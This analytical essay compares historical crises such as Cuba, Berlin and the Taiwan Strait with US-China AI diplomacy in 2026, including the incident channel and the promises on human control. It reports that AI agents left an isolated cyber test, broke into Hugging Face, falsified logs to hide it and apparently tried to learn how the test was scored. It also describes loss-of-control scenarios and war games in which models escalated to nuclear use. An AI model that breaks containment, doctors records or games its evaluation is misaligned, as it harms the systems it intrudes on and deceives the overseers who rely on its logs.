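Soon after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator, John McCloy, that the United States would never be able to do this to Moscow again. In 1962, the Soviet Union had a few dozen missiles that could reach America from Soviet soil, and the United States had several times as many. By the time of the SALT arms talks, the Soviet Union had 1,618 land-based launchers to the Americans' 1,054. Moscow had planned some of these missiles before the crisis, so the crisis doesn't explain the whole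 build-up. But Soviet leaders concluded that weakness had forced them to back down.

The build-up also helps to explain why limits on strategic arms came almost a decade after the crisis. While the Soviet Union was far behind, it had little interest in freezing the balance, and the United States had little reason to bargain. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia then delayed the talks, which began in November 1969. If the humiliation in Cuba encouraged the Soviet Union to catch up, the crisis may have contributed to SALT by way of a dangerous arms race, a step that the revival scenario does not include.

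In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, Nye (1987) found different degrees of learning in five areas: the destructive power of nuclear weapons, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race and the structure of the two arsenals. He also distinguished simple learning, in which a government finds better means to the same ends, from complex learning, in which it reconsiders the ends. A hotline requires only simple learning, since two governments that still want to defeat each other can both want to avoid accidental war. The step back in the Multilateral Resurgence scenario requires complex learning, because both governments have to decide that the rivalry itself is too dangerous.

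There is little sign that the Soviet military had settled, soon after the Cuban missile crisis, whether nuclear war could serve political ends. Nye cites a Soviet general who wrote in 1965 that it was a dangerous illusion to think thermonuclear war still could. But a lieutenant colonel, Rybkin, warned that it was harmful to rule out victory in advance. Nye also cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who suspected that American caution with nuclear weapons owed more to morality and public relations than to fear of escalation. If Gaddis was right, restraint that looks like a lesson from a near-catastrophe may have had other causes.

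### Crises that taught governments to stand firm

Before 1914, the European powers survived one crisis after another and became more hostile. In 1905 Kaiser Wilhelm II landed in Tangier to challenge French influence in Morocco. A multilateral conference of 13 states at Algeciras settled the matter the next year, mostly in France's favour, but did nothing to end the rivalry. French and British officers began to plan together for a war with Germany. In 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to Agadir, and France gave it land in central Africa to settle the dispute. Nationalists in both countries thought their own government had given away too much. Germany enlarged its army in 1912 and 1913, and France lengthened military service.

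The crises over Berlin had similar results. The Soviet blockade of 1948–49 ended without fighting, but by then the Western powers had founded NATO. Khrushchev reopened the dispute with an ultimatum in November 1958, and in October 1961 American and Soviet tanks faced each other across a checkpoint for about 16 hours. Kennedy and Khrushchev arranged a withdrawal through a private channel, which showed that they could control their forces. But no wider agreement followed, and a year later Khrushchev had missiles in Cuba. The four powers that had occupied Berlin agreed on its status only in September 1971.

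The evidence from India and Pakistan is mixed. In February 1999 their prime ministers met in Lahore and promised to work on reducing nuclear risks, including by giving advance notice of missile tests. Pakistani forces were already preparing to cross the line that divides Kashmir, and the Kargil war began within months. After militants attacked India's parliament in December 2001, the two countries massed hundreds of thousands of soldiers on the border. They agreed to a ceasefire in Kashmir in November 2003, then held peace talks, and in 2005 formally agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests. The border crisis seems to have led to cooperation after a delay, though American pressure also played a part.

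The talks between India and Pakistan broke down after gunmen from Pakistan killed more than 160 people in Mumbai in November 2008. India answered later attacks with more force each time, sending soldiers across the Line of Control in 2016 and aircraft into Pakistan in 2019. In May 2025 the two countries fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft. Their military commanders then used an old hotline to arrange the ceasefire, so it was still useful even though the two countries had lost the trust they had when they set it up.

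### Crises that led to modest agreements

American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s harassing each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It forbids ships to simulate attacks on each other and requires regular meetings between naval officers. The agreement came from repeated small dangers rather than a single terrifying event. Commanders on both sides had grown tired of incidents that damaged ships and careers, and they could fix the problem without an end to the Cold War. Officers kept meeting in the early 1980s, when most other relations between the two countries were bad.

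In September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. In November NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet forces went on alert, though the public on both sides knew nothing about it. An American intelligence review in 1990 took the Soviet alarm seriously, but the historian Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Moscow never came close to expecting an attack.

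Later reports of Soviet fear seem to have affected Ronald Reagan, who had found it hard to believe that anyone in Moscow expected the United States to strike first. He called for dialogue in January 1984. But the Soviet Union had just walked out of missile talks, and the two countries did not sign a treaty abolishing their medium-range missiles until December 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power. The reports may have changed Reagan's mind, but cooperation also requires a willing leader on the other side.

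### What the systematic studies found

Leng (1983), in *When Will They Ever Learn?*, studied six pairs of states that each went through three successive crises. He expected policymakers to judge a crisis by whether they had won it, and to interpret the result through a belief in power and resolve. They would therefore repeat a strategy that had worked, but conclude after a failure that they had been too soft. Using records of what each state did, Leng found a significant shift towards more coercive bargaining after failure.

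This contradicts the scenario's second step, in which a crisis convinces leaders to compete less. It also fits the Soviet reaction to the Cuban missile crisis fairly well, though Moscow acted on its new resolve by building missiles and did not soon repeat a challenge on that scale. *Crisis Learning Games* (Leng 1988) later used game theory to show why becoming more coercive was likely to bring results that neither side wanted.

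Leng's first study covers three crises for each pair of states, so each pair had two chances to learn from the previous one. The finding is based on only 12 transitions from one crisis to the next, or 24 if each state is counted separately. Leng also chose pairs that kept having crises, which excluded any two states so frightened by their first crisis that they never had another. The study is therefore good evidence about rivals that fail to step back, but it is of little use for estimating how many succeed.

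Michael Colaresi and William Thompson studied the same problem in *Hot Spots or Hot Hands?* (2002), using a much larger set of international crises. They found that the danger of escalation to war tended to grow as rivals went through more crises. This doesn't prove that the earlier crises caused the later danger, because the most hostile pairs would have more crises anyway. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments usually become more careful after a crisis.

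Other research examines what ends long rivalries. *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, by Diehl and Goertz, identifies 1,166 rivalries since 1816 and classes 63 of them as enduring, including the American-Soviet and Indian-Pakistani ones. An earlier study, *The Initiation and Termination of Enduring Rivalries* (Goertz and Diehl 1995), compared the dates when such rivalries began and ended with the dates of large political shocks, which included world wars, changes of territory, shifts in the distribution of power, civil wars and national independence. It found that shocks were "a modest necessary condition", with world wars, civil wars and independence having the strongest effect.

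This finding supports the scenario less than people sometimes suggest when they cite it as evidence that it takes a crisis to end a rivalry. Every shock on the list changes who holds power or what they can do with it, while a missile crisis that ends before war leaves both governments, both armies and the original dispute in place. Also, even if rivalries rarely end without a shock, a shock can be a poor predictor that one will end. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine in ten rivalries that ended had recently been through a shock, but so had eight in ten of those that continued. Knowing that a shock had happened would then barely help you predict whether a rivalry would end.

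Rivalries may also end for other reasons. In *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration*, D. Scott Bennett treats the end of a rivalry as a bargain between leaders with several aims. He argues that researchers should test shocks together with security threats, the importance of the disputed issue, democracy and changes of regime. By that standard, a reconciliation that follows both a scare and a change of leader, as in the 1980s, is weak evidence that the scare caused it.

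### The crises that became wars

All these cases are subject to selection bias, because they include only crises that stopped short of catastrophe. The crisis of July 1914 resembled the earlier ones over Morocco and the Balkans for several weeks, and if the powers had settled it, historians might now count it as a near-catastrophe too. It is excluded because it led to the First World War.

Suppose that 100 equally dangerous confrontations occur, that 20 lead to war, and that 24 of the other 80 lead to serious cooperation. Counting only the 80 near-catastrophes gives a success rate of 30 percent and no wars. But at the start of any such confrontation, the chance of cooperation is 24 percent and the chance of war is 20 percent. Whatever the real numbers are, leaving out the wars makes crises look more useful than they are.

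Memory also biases the evidence. People remember the Cuban missile crisis partly because treaties followed it, and far fewer remember the tank standoff in Berlin. Governments also reach agreements in calmer periods. In December 1959 the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries signed a treaty that kept weapons out of Antarctica, although nobody had come close to war over the continent. Even if agreements rarely follow crises, they might still be more common then than in ordinary times, but none of these studies measures the difference.

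### Have US-Chinese crises opened channels or closed them?

The US-Chinese record is more relevant than any analogy, although none of its crises came as close to nuclear war as Cuba did.

| Crisis | What closed | What opened |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan Strait, 1954–55 | Almost nothing, since official ties barely existed | Talks between ambassadors from August 1955 |
| Taiwan Strait, 1995–96 | High-level visits and some military contacts | Summits in 1997 and 1998, and a maritime agreement in January 1998 |
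| Belgrade embassy bombing, 1999 | Military contacts and talks on arms control and human rights | Nothing new |
| EP-3 collision, 2001 | Most military contacts | Nothing new |
| Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | Three military channels, and cooperation on climate, drugs and crime | Nothing new |
| Balloon, February 2023 | A visit by the US secretary of state | The Woodside summit in November, which restored military channels |

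In the first of these crises, Chinese forces shelled islands held by Taiwan, and Eisenhower's government threatened to use nuclear weapons. In April 1955 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, offered to talk, and the ambassadors' meetings began in Geneva that summer. Mao Zedong's government had decided a few months earlier to build its own atomic bomb. As after the Cuban missile crisis, the weaker side both opened a channel of communication and armed itself. The talks didn't prevent another crisis over the same islands in 1958.

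The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 is the best case for the scenario. After Washington let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit Cornell University, China fired missiles into waters near the island, and in March 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. Relations then improved. Jiang Zemin visited Washington in 1997, and Bill Clinton visited China in 1998. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 set up regular talks between the two countries' officers about safety at sea, but it was weaker than the American-Soviet agreement of 1972 because it contained few rules for ships and aircraft. China also bought Russian destroyers with anti-ship missiles and worked on ways to keep American carriers at a distance, which suggests that Chinese officers drew much the same lesson as Kuznetsov had.

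In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government blamed faulty maps, but many people in China didn't believe it. Presidents Clinton and Jiang had a new direct telephone link, but Jiang did not take Clinton's call for several days. China suspended military contacts. The bombing also delayed an agreement on terms for China to join the WTO, but the two governments reached one six months later, so they could still cooperate where both had something to gain.

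Two years later a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. The maritime agreement for dealing with such incidents was already in place, but American officials had difficulty reaching anyone in authority in Beijing. Washington itself then restricted military contacts. Relations recovered mainly after the September 11 attacks gave the United States another enemy.

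China cut much more in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It cancelled calls between regional commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the meetings under the 1998 agreement while it was firing missiles around the island. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the country, and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, that November and agreed to restore the military channels and cooperation on drugs, and to hold a first round of talks on AI. Apart from the AI talks, this mostly returned the relationship to where it had been in July 2022.

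These crises therefore closed channels, and later diplomacy usually reopened the same ones. Only the Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s and 1990s led to much that was new. The two governments have also made progress without a major crisis. In November 2014 they signed two memoranda, one on notifying each other of large military activities and one on safe conduct at sea and in the air. A near-collision between their warships the year before may have helped, but it was not generally seen as having nearly started a war.

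Part of the difficulty is that Washington tends to regard a hotline as a safety measure that is most useful when relations are worst, while Beijing has often treated contact as a favour it can withdraw to show displeasure. Some Chinese strategists also worry that reliable safety measures would encourage American ships and aircraft to operate closer to China. Beijing had earlier treated Moscow similarly. When Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Beijing, and the Chinese operator refused to connect him.

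These crises may well have been too mild to make the two countries cooperate. Refusing a phone call about a balloon carries little risk, but a leader who expected missiles within the hour would probably answer. If so, the scenario depends on a crisis worse than any the two countries have had since the 1950s, and they would have to get through its first hours with channels that have failed in much easier conditions.

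### When a crisis is likely to help

Rival powers seem most likely to step back after a near-catastrophe when both are frightened, both can control their forces, neither can put all the blame on the other, both leaders are secure at home, and someone has a proposal ready. The evidence for these conditions comes from a small number of cases and depends heavily on the Cuban missile crisis.

A crisis that scares leaders enough to change their behavior may also be one they can't control. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (Bell and Macdonald 2019) argues that nuclear crises differ in how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and in how well leaders can control escalation. If leaders keep full control, as they did at the Berlin checkpoint, the crisis may not scare them enough to change anything, and if they lose control, it may end in war. The range between these outcomes is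 too narrow for anyone to plan a crisis that falls within it. The Cuban missile crisis did fall within it, because Kennedy and Khrushchev saw their control slipping on October 27 but still had enough to stop the next day.

Blame matters because a government that thinks it is innocent will ask the other side to change. China saw itself as the victim in 1999 and 2001, and the United States saw itself as the victim in 2023. After the Cuban missile crisis, each government publicly blamed the other, but Kennedy and Khrushchev had privately traded concessions, and both had seen their own forces do things they had not ordered. Privately recognizing shared blame may be enough for rivals to agree on a hotline, but a wide public settlement probably requires more than that.

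Leaders also need to survive the compromise politically. Secrecy about the American concession on Turkey helped Kennedy look like the winner, so he could argue for the test ban without seeming weak. Khrushchev could not reveal the concession and looked like the loser. He stayed in power long enough to sign the treaty, but his colleagues removed him in October 1964, and his gamble in Cuba was among their complaints. The settlement might have failed if both leaders had needed to show a victory.

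The last condition is the only one officials can meet in advance. Fear fades after a crisis, so governments that only then start drafting may miss the period in which they are willing to sign. In 1962 diplomats had already discussed a link between leaders, and Moscow had a draft partial test ban, which it had rejected two months before the missiles were found. Even with all five conditions more or less in place, the next year's agreements produced only a teletype line and a ban on some nuclear tests.

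## Could an AI incident have the same effect, and did those of 2026?

An accident or attack involving AI could frighten Washington and Beijing as badly as the Cuban missile crisis frightened Washington and Moscow. But in most plausible cases, only one side would be frightened, or neither would know whom to blame. The incidents of 2026 were much milder, but they probably helped bring about a dialogue on AI, an agreement to set up a channel for reporting incidents, and a spoken understanding about human control of military decisions. The two governments took these steps without a near-catastrophe, and while their dispute over chips was getting worse.

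### Four crises that AI could cause

In a military clash, AI would mainly leave commanders less time to decide. Suppose American and Chinese drones meet near Taiwan, each with software that lets it return fire, and one misreads a turn and shoots. Commanders on both sides would then receive automated assessments faster than anyone could check them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to act faster than its opponents. He worries that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations.

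Nuclear warning is the extreme version of this problem. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system showed five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. An officer used to trusting a system that was almost always right might have decided differently.

A clash of this kind comes closest to the Cuban missile crisis. Both governments would be afraid, and both might have seen their own weapons do things that nobody had ordered, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did on October 27, 1962. But the clash would be harder to control. Kennedy and Khrushchev had a day to stop, and the faster the machines act, the less time leaders would have.

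A cyberattack by autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, could start without any government's knowledge. An American company's agents might break into a Chinese power utility during a badly isolated test, and Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, cites Christopher LaRoche's point in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion is not deliberate. The attack would frighten the victim but might only embarrass the country the agents came from.

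Loss of control, where the developer cannot stop or correct the system at all, is a wider danger. If such a system spread to computers in many countries, Washington and Beijing would face a common threat, as in Burrows's Strange Bedfellows. But a company from one of the two countries would probably have built it. Most observers think American companies are trying harder than Chinese ones to build general-purpose superhuman AI, so Beijing could say the Americans had caused the problem and should be the ones to stop.

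Theft or sabotage of a rival's AI project is the type of incident least likely to have the same effect. Theft angers the victim and pleases the thief, so it doesn't frighten both. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models by training on their output, though it did not accuse the Chinese government of approving them. In November Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia after confirming a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. According to American accounts, neither president raised the matter in Shenzhen. The main result was more pressure in Washington for chip controls.

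Well-executed sabotage would look like an accident. The Stuxnet program, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have written, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges for months while engineers looked for mechanical faults. After Iran learned what had happened, it built up its own cyber forces.

The table compares these crises with the conditions that seem to have helped after Cuba.

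| Crisis | Would both be frightened? | Could both stop it? | Would they share the blame? | Was a proposal ready in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military clash sped up by AI | Yes, if people died or nuclear forces went on alert | Doubtful | Possibly, if machines on both sides had made mistakes | Partly: military hotlines and promises of human control |
| Cyberattack by agents | Mainly the victim | Probably, if the developer could find the agents | No | Partly: an incident channel without agreed procedures |
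| Loss of control | Yes, if it crossed borders | Doubtful | Only if both were building similar systems | Very little |
| Theft or sabotage | Mainly the victim | Yes | No | None |

The remaining condition, that both leaders are secure at home, depends more on when the crisis happens. In November 2026, Trump had two years left in office. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, William Yang of the International Crisis Group says Democrats have signalled they will push for stricter chip controls once the new Congress meets in January. A president in that position would find it hard to defend a secret concession like the one Kennedy made on Turkey.

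### Why AI is harder to see than missiles

In 1962 everybody knew whose missiles were in Cuba, and the United States showed its photographs of them to the UN Security Council on October 25. When the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles, its crews uncovered them on deck so that American pilots could count them. Evidence this clear showed each side what the other had done and when the danger was over.

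An AI incident can differ from the Cuban missile crisis in that the party responsible may not know at first that it is responsible. The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, took place on July 11–13, 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably done it. Kennedy and Khrushchev took less time than that, six days, to settle the public part of the missile crisis.

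The agents were supposed to be isolated from the outside world during a test of their cyber skills. VOA reported that nearly 700 of them took part in the break-in and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would be scored. An intelligence service would probably not have guessed that motive, because a skilled, coordinated break-in with falsified logs looks like the work of a hostile state.

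Both companies were American, so no government had to decide that week whether to retaliate against another. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. As an American ally, it had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington. If the portal had been Chinese, Beijing could have suspected one in the first days.

A denial would not have settled the matter, because a guilty government would issue one too. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 70 percent chance that an intrusion was deliberate, and that Washington would deny it 95 percent of the time if innocent and 80 percent of the time if guilty. After a denial, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate is

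(0.70 × 0.80) / (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.95) = 0.66.

The call has hardly helped. Now suppose Washington also hands over detailed records from the developer, and a guilty government could produce equally convincing records only 10 percent of the time. The 0.80 in the formula becomes 0.10, and the result falls to about 0.20. These numbers are invented, but the calculation suggests that a hotline is much more useful if the two sides have agreed beforehand what evidence they will exchange.

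Private companies hold most of that evidence, and some of it is commercially or militarily sensitive. Agents can also run on rented machines in third countries. If a Chinese open-weight model attacked an American hospital, anyone in the world could have downloaded and launched it. It would also be hard to prove that the crisis had ended, because aerial photographs can't show that every copy of a program has been removed.

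### What war games add

There has never been a serious US-Chinese crisis over AI, so some researchers have played through imaginary ones. In the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising*, teams represent governments and AI companies over several simulated years. They choose what to research, whom to spy on and whether to negotiate, and facilitators decide what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the facilitators' experience of 43 games. In these games, teams often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of AI development, and good outcomes almost always required coordination between teams with strong reasons to compete.

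That last finding suggests that cooperation is close to necessary for a good outcome, but it doesn't show whether a crisis makes cooperation likely. Answering that would require counting the games with and without a serious crisis and comparing how often each group produced a lasting agreement. The facilitators' impressions are useful for noticing patterns, but they can't replace that count.

RAND, an American research institute, studied a crisis much like the mistaken cyberattack. In its exercise *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025), participants played the president's senior security advisers during cyberattacks that damaged critical infrastructure and killed people. They didn't know at first whether a state, a terrorist group or AI agents acting on their own were responsible, and their plans depended heavily on which they suspected. They saw a need for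 deterrence or retaliation if the attacker was a hostile state, but a reason to work with other governments if it was an AI system outside anyone's control. The same attack could therefore push the United States towards China or away from it, depending on what American officials believed in the first hours.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes another war game, set in a future East Asia where the opposing forces relied on autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. To show resolve, players also changed how much freedom they gave their machines, much as Cold War leaders put bombers on alert. This is a problem for any promise to keep humans in control, because a government might deliberately loosen that control during a crisis to frighten its opponent.

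*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how more than 200 national security experts and a set of language models responded to the same fictional US-Chinese crisis. Humans and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on which model the researchers used and how they instructed it. Telling a model that its players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference. Kenneth Payne of King's College London later had three newer models play rival leaders in nuclear crises, and he reports in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) that they used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every game.

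Researchers can run hundreds of games between models in a night. The results help in assessing the risk that an AI adviser would push a president towards escalation, but they are poor evidence of how a frightened president would behave afterwards, because the models did not respond even to the most extreme human personalities.

Games with human players are good at finding confusions that planners missed, such as two teams interpreting the same signal in opposite ways, but they have a related limit. No player believes that their family may die that night, and the people who write the rules also decide which crises occur and how bad they are. Most crisis exercises end soon after the crisis does, so a day-long game can show almost nothing about the later period in Multilateral Resurgence, when leaders have to persuade generals and legislators to accept restraint.

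### From Woodside to the Beijing summit

US-China diplomacy on AI started badly. At Woodside in November 2023, Biden and Xi authorised talks on the dangers of AI, and the delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap, which is the Chinese side of the concern about relative gains.

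Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is narrower than keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes the agreement. A military could keep the promise and still use AI to interpret radar data, rank targets or advise the president. Agreement was probably easier because neither side had to give up anything it was known to want. But Sullivan valued the agreement as a "breaking of the seal", because it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI.

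Sullivan then urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but found little interest. That changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic, an American AI company, announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because it could break into computer systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

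It is less clear that the two sides were alarmed by the same thing. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". Some Chinese laboratory leaders had said they might never catch up. A country can fear a powerful American cyberweapon without fearing that AI will escape human control, and only fear of a shared danger would give it a clear reason for mutual restraint. Washington was divided too. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on governing AI because they saw a winner-take-all race.

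Trump and Xi met in Beijing on May 13–15. Fudan University (2026) argued that the meeting moved AI into a more practical framework for dialogue and that the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* found the promise of the new channels uncertain. American officials were openly discussing an emergency channel two months before the agents broke into Hugging Face, just as diplomats had discussed a hotline before the missiles reached Cuba. The break-in did not create the idea, though it may have made the proposal more urgent, and it gave officials a concrete example of what the channel was for.

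### What they agreed in September

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, and the Americans used the meeting to propose an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. China's Commerce Ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already discussed AI at the Geneva talks two years earlier.

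Putting AI under the trade talks may help explain why Beijing had become more willing to discuss it. In Geneva the Americans wanted to talk about safety and the Chinese about chips. In the trade talks Beijing can raise both with the same officials. But a safety channel attached to those talks could suffer when they go badly, and Beijing has often suspended contacts to show displeasure.

The White House published the results late on September 25, the last day of the visit, and China also announced them. The table shows the American and Chinese wording side by side and includes the November meeting in Shenzhen. "SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI.

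| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to call it SI | AI |
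| Human control, in November | Humans take part in military decisions, and SI does not take major military actions autonomously | The two countries should work together to keep AI under human control |

The American and Chinese texts agree almost completely on the dialogue and the channel. The dispute over the name is minor, although the White House announced an agreement on terminology that Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, ignored the next day in *Urgent* (2026). The texts differ more on human control, because only the American version mentions the armed forces.

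Neither text defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash. The experts who spoke to VOA set different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face occurred between the US and China, it would probably require an alert under Triolo's threshold but might not under Chan's.

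Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A country responsible for an accident would use the channel to warn the other, even though doing so would hurt its own reputation somewhat. If the attack were deliberate, the victim would call to complain, and the other side would have every reason to deny it. One channel could serve both purposes, but officials might stop believing the warnings if it also carried many accusations.

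EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Bessent and He are economic officials, and neither commands cyber or military forces. Triolo thinks the job needs technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions, while Sisson says anything that affects nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. This matters because American officials had trouble getting through to Beijing in 1999, 2001 and 2023.

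The two governments have not said what they will share. Even the kind of notification each side would give is an open question, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). An honest alert could reveal what an unreleased American model can do or how far a secret Chinese programme has got. Triolo adds that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, because officials can't share incidents they don't know about. He thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods if it protects sensitive information well enough.

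### What happened in Shenzhen

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would go somewhat further than a hotline, because two governments that use similar tests could begin to compare how dangerous their models are, which is hard to do from outside.

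Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, alongside a summit of Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA noted that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement, so the claim rests on the word of one US official. In Xinhua's account of what Xi told Trump, printed by Rediff (2026), Xi spoke only of preventing security risks from AI and keeping it under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's claim but doesn't confirm it.

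Bessent also described the agreement in two different ways. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he says first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that no major operation should start without human involvement. Taken literally, the broader version would rule out the automatic guns that the US and Chinese navies carry to shoot down incoming missiles, and neither navy would give those up. The narrower version is more believable but depends on what counts as major. Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or whether someone would have to confirm every strike. If approving the operation is enough, an army could hand over nearly all its targeting to software without breaking the agreement.

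Trump said that he and Xi both favoured safeguards "at least on a minimal basis", according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* (translated from Czech). Asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

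Even so, the Shenzhen understanding covers more than the Lima accord did. Lima did not cover a conventional attack near Taiwan, which is more likely to start a war than a nuclear launch. But the Lima accord was in writing, and both governments endorsed the same sentence. If they want Shenzhen to have similar weight, they will need to endorse a shared written statement again.

It is uncertain whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese site UDN, reported that the two sides had set it for November 27, but named no source. It also said that they had promised in September to hold a round in the fourth quarter, whereas both governments had said November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published on November 24, still described the round as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a result by December 1. The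 officials may have met privately, or Washington and Beijing may have decided that the conversation in Shenzhen was enough. A short delay would matter little, but dropping the round without announcing it would matter a good deal, because a regular meeting is most of what the two governments agreed in September.

### Chips in the same week

The Commerce Department announced its new limits on renting chips abroad days before Trump and Xi met. According to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, also heads the Treasury. After returning from Asia, he described the agreement with Xi and defended the chip rule in the same CNBC interview. He saw no contradiction because he considered a promise about human control unrelated to competition.

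On December 1, China's Commerce Ministry complained that US rules on remote computing and semiconductors were meant to hold back Chinese AI, and objected to US sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups accused of stealing trade secrets, as World Journal's *美政府示警投資風險 北京：惡意干涉中國內政* reported. The ministry said American measures departed from the consensus between the two presidents. But it still called for "strategic stability", the phrase the leaders had adopted, and did not threaten to end the AI dialogue. China cancelled several channels of communication within days of Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. The restraint this time is mildly encouraging, though the chip rule was a much smaller provocation than the visit, and the truce gives Beijing other reasons not to escalate before January.

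### A habit of talking, or a ceiling?

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology titled their essay on the September summit *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026). The case for such a habit is that officials who already know each other, and know what an alert looks like, will lose less time when something goes wrong. The Incidents at Sea Agreement worked roughly this way because naval officers kept meeting even when relations were poor. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal is for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could support later ones. Some analysts in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) went further, arguing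 that the AI channel would matter more in the long run than the tariff truce.

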